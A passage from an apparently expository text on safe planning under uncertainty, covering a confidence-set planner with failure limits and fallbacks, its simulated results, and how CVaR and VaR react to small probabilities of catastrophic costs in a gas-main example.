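2. It searches a limited number of steps ahead and estimates how often each plan would succeed or fail under each fault in the set.
3. It rejects any plan with a failure probability above 0.10 under any of these faults, then picks the plan with the best worst-case success.
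4. If no plan is left, it uses a fallback that is acceptable under every fault in the set. If there is no such fallback, it takes the least risky option.

The true failure probability of a plan that passes step 3 is at most the limit within the set plus δ_c. With a limit of 0.10 and δ_c = 0.05, the bound is 0.15. The last resort in step 4 has no such guarantee. The confidence set protects only against errors in belief, so an agent that allowed each new plan a fresh 0.10 could still accumulate risk, as the driver on the racetrack did.

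Guo and Wang tested the planner on simulated faults in computer services and on a damaged robot in a grid, each with and without sudden losses of resources. It stayed within the failure limit in all four settings. Several other planners succeeded more often but exceeded the limit. In the grid with sudden losses, a planner that combined success and failure into one objective had the highest success score, 0.91, but a failure rate of 0.32. Guo and Wang's planner scored between 0.007 and 0.35 higher on success than the best alternative that stayed within the limit. The smallest gain was over a planner with recursive limits, the approach of Ho and colleagues.

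Without the fallback, the failure rate rose to between 0.36 and 0.63. Without the actions that let several faults share one recovery plan, the success score fell by 0.12 to 0.34, and substituting other actions of equal cost recovered none of the loss. This is good evidence that changing the situation helps. But no experiment replaced the confidence set with an ordinary posterior, so the results don't show how much the set contributes. The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates of the failure probabilities.

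### Small probabilities of extreme costs

A posterior may also be wrong about constraints it considers very unlikely, and the effect depends on the risk measure. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li study what happens if one adds a small probability ε of a cost κ to an existing distribution. They call this contamination, and show that

new CVaR ≥ (1 − ε) · old CVaR + ε · κ

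However small ε is, a large enough κ can raise CVaR by any amount. VaR barely changes as long as ε is below α.

Suppose there is a 0.001 probability that a gas main runs under the zone and that entering would cause an explosion costing 10,000. The CVaR of entering regardless of the sign, evaluated at the start with α = 0.1, rises from 2 to 102. If the explosion cost a million, it would rise to about 10,002. VaR is 0 in every case, and the violation probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.021, well within a limit of 0.05. If the violation probability had already been just below α, the gas main could raise VaR, but only to 10, the cost of an ordinary violation, however much the explosion cost.

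Shapiro and Li conclude that measures such as VaR are a natural choice when this kind of robustness matters. They also note that some authors see CVaR's sensitivity as an advantage because CVaR takes large losses into account.

Which behaviour is better depends on where the 0.001 probability came from. If it came from a faulty sensor or a careless prior, an agent that abandons its route is overreacting. If there really may be a gas main, an agent that treats a cost of 10,000 like a cost of 10 is dangerous. Evidence will rarely settle which is the case. The detour has the lower CVaR once the probability of a gas main exceeds 0.00002, and showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below that would take about 150,000 safe entries into different zones. Demonstrations can't supply that many, so the CVaR mostly reflects the designer's prior.

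But needless caution loses only 4, whereas a wrong entry could lose 10,000. When a violation would be catastrophic, a designer should therefore want the agent to respond even to a small probability of one, and a chance constraint that ignores severity is a poor safeguard.

However, one can imagine almost any action leading to a catastrophe. If the detour carried the same 0.001 risk of a loss of 10,000, its CVaR would be 104, compared with 102 for entering, and an agent that minimised CVaR would enter as before. An agent with a CVaR limit of 5 would have no permitted plan. With confidence sets, the designer must similarly choose whether to keep very improbable constraints. A constraint with a prior of one in a million stays in the set of Neiswanger and Ramdas until there is strong evidence against it. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues would usually drop it immediately, unless the designer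 set the required share to about one in a million, which would make the guardrail extremely cautious.

A designer can instead list the constraints whose violation would be catastrophic and give each one its own strict limit, with an ordinary chance constraint for the rest. The agent then doesn't have to treat every improbable rule as a possible disaster, but it has no special protection against a catastrophe that the designer didn't list.
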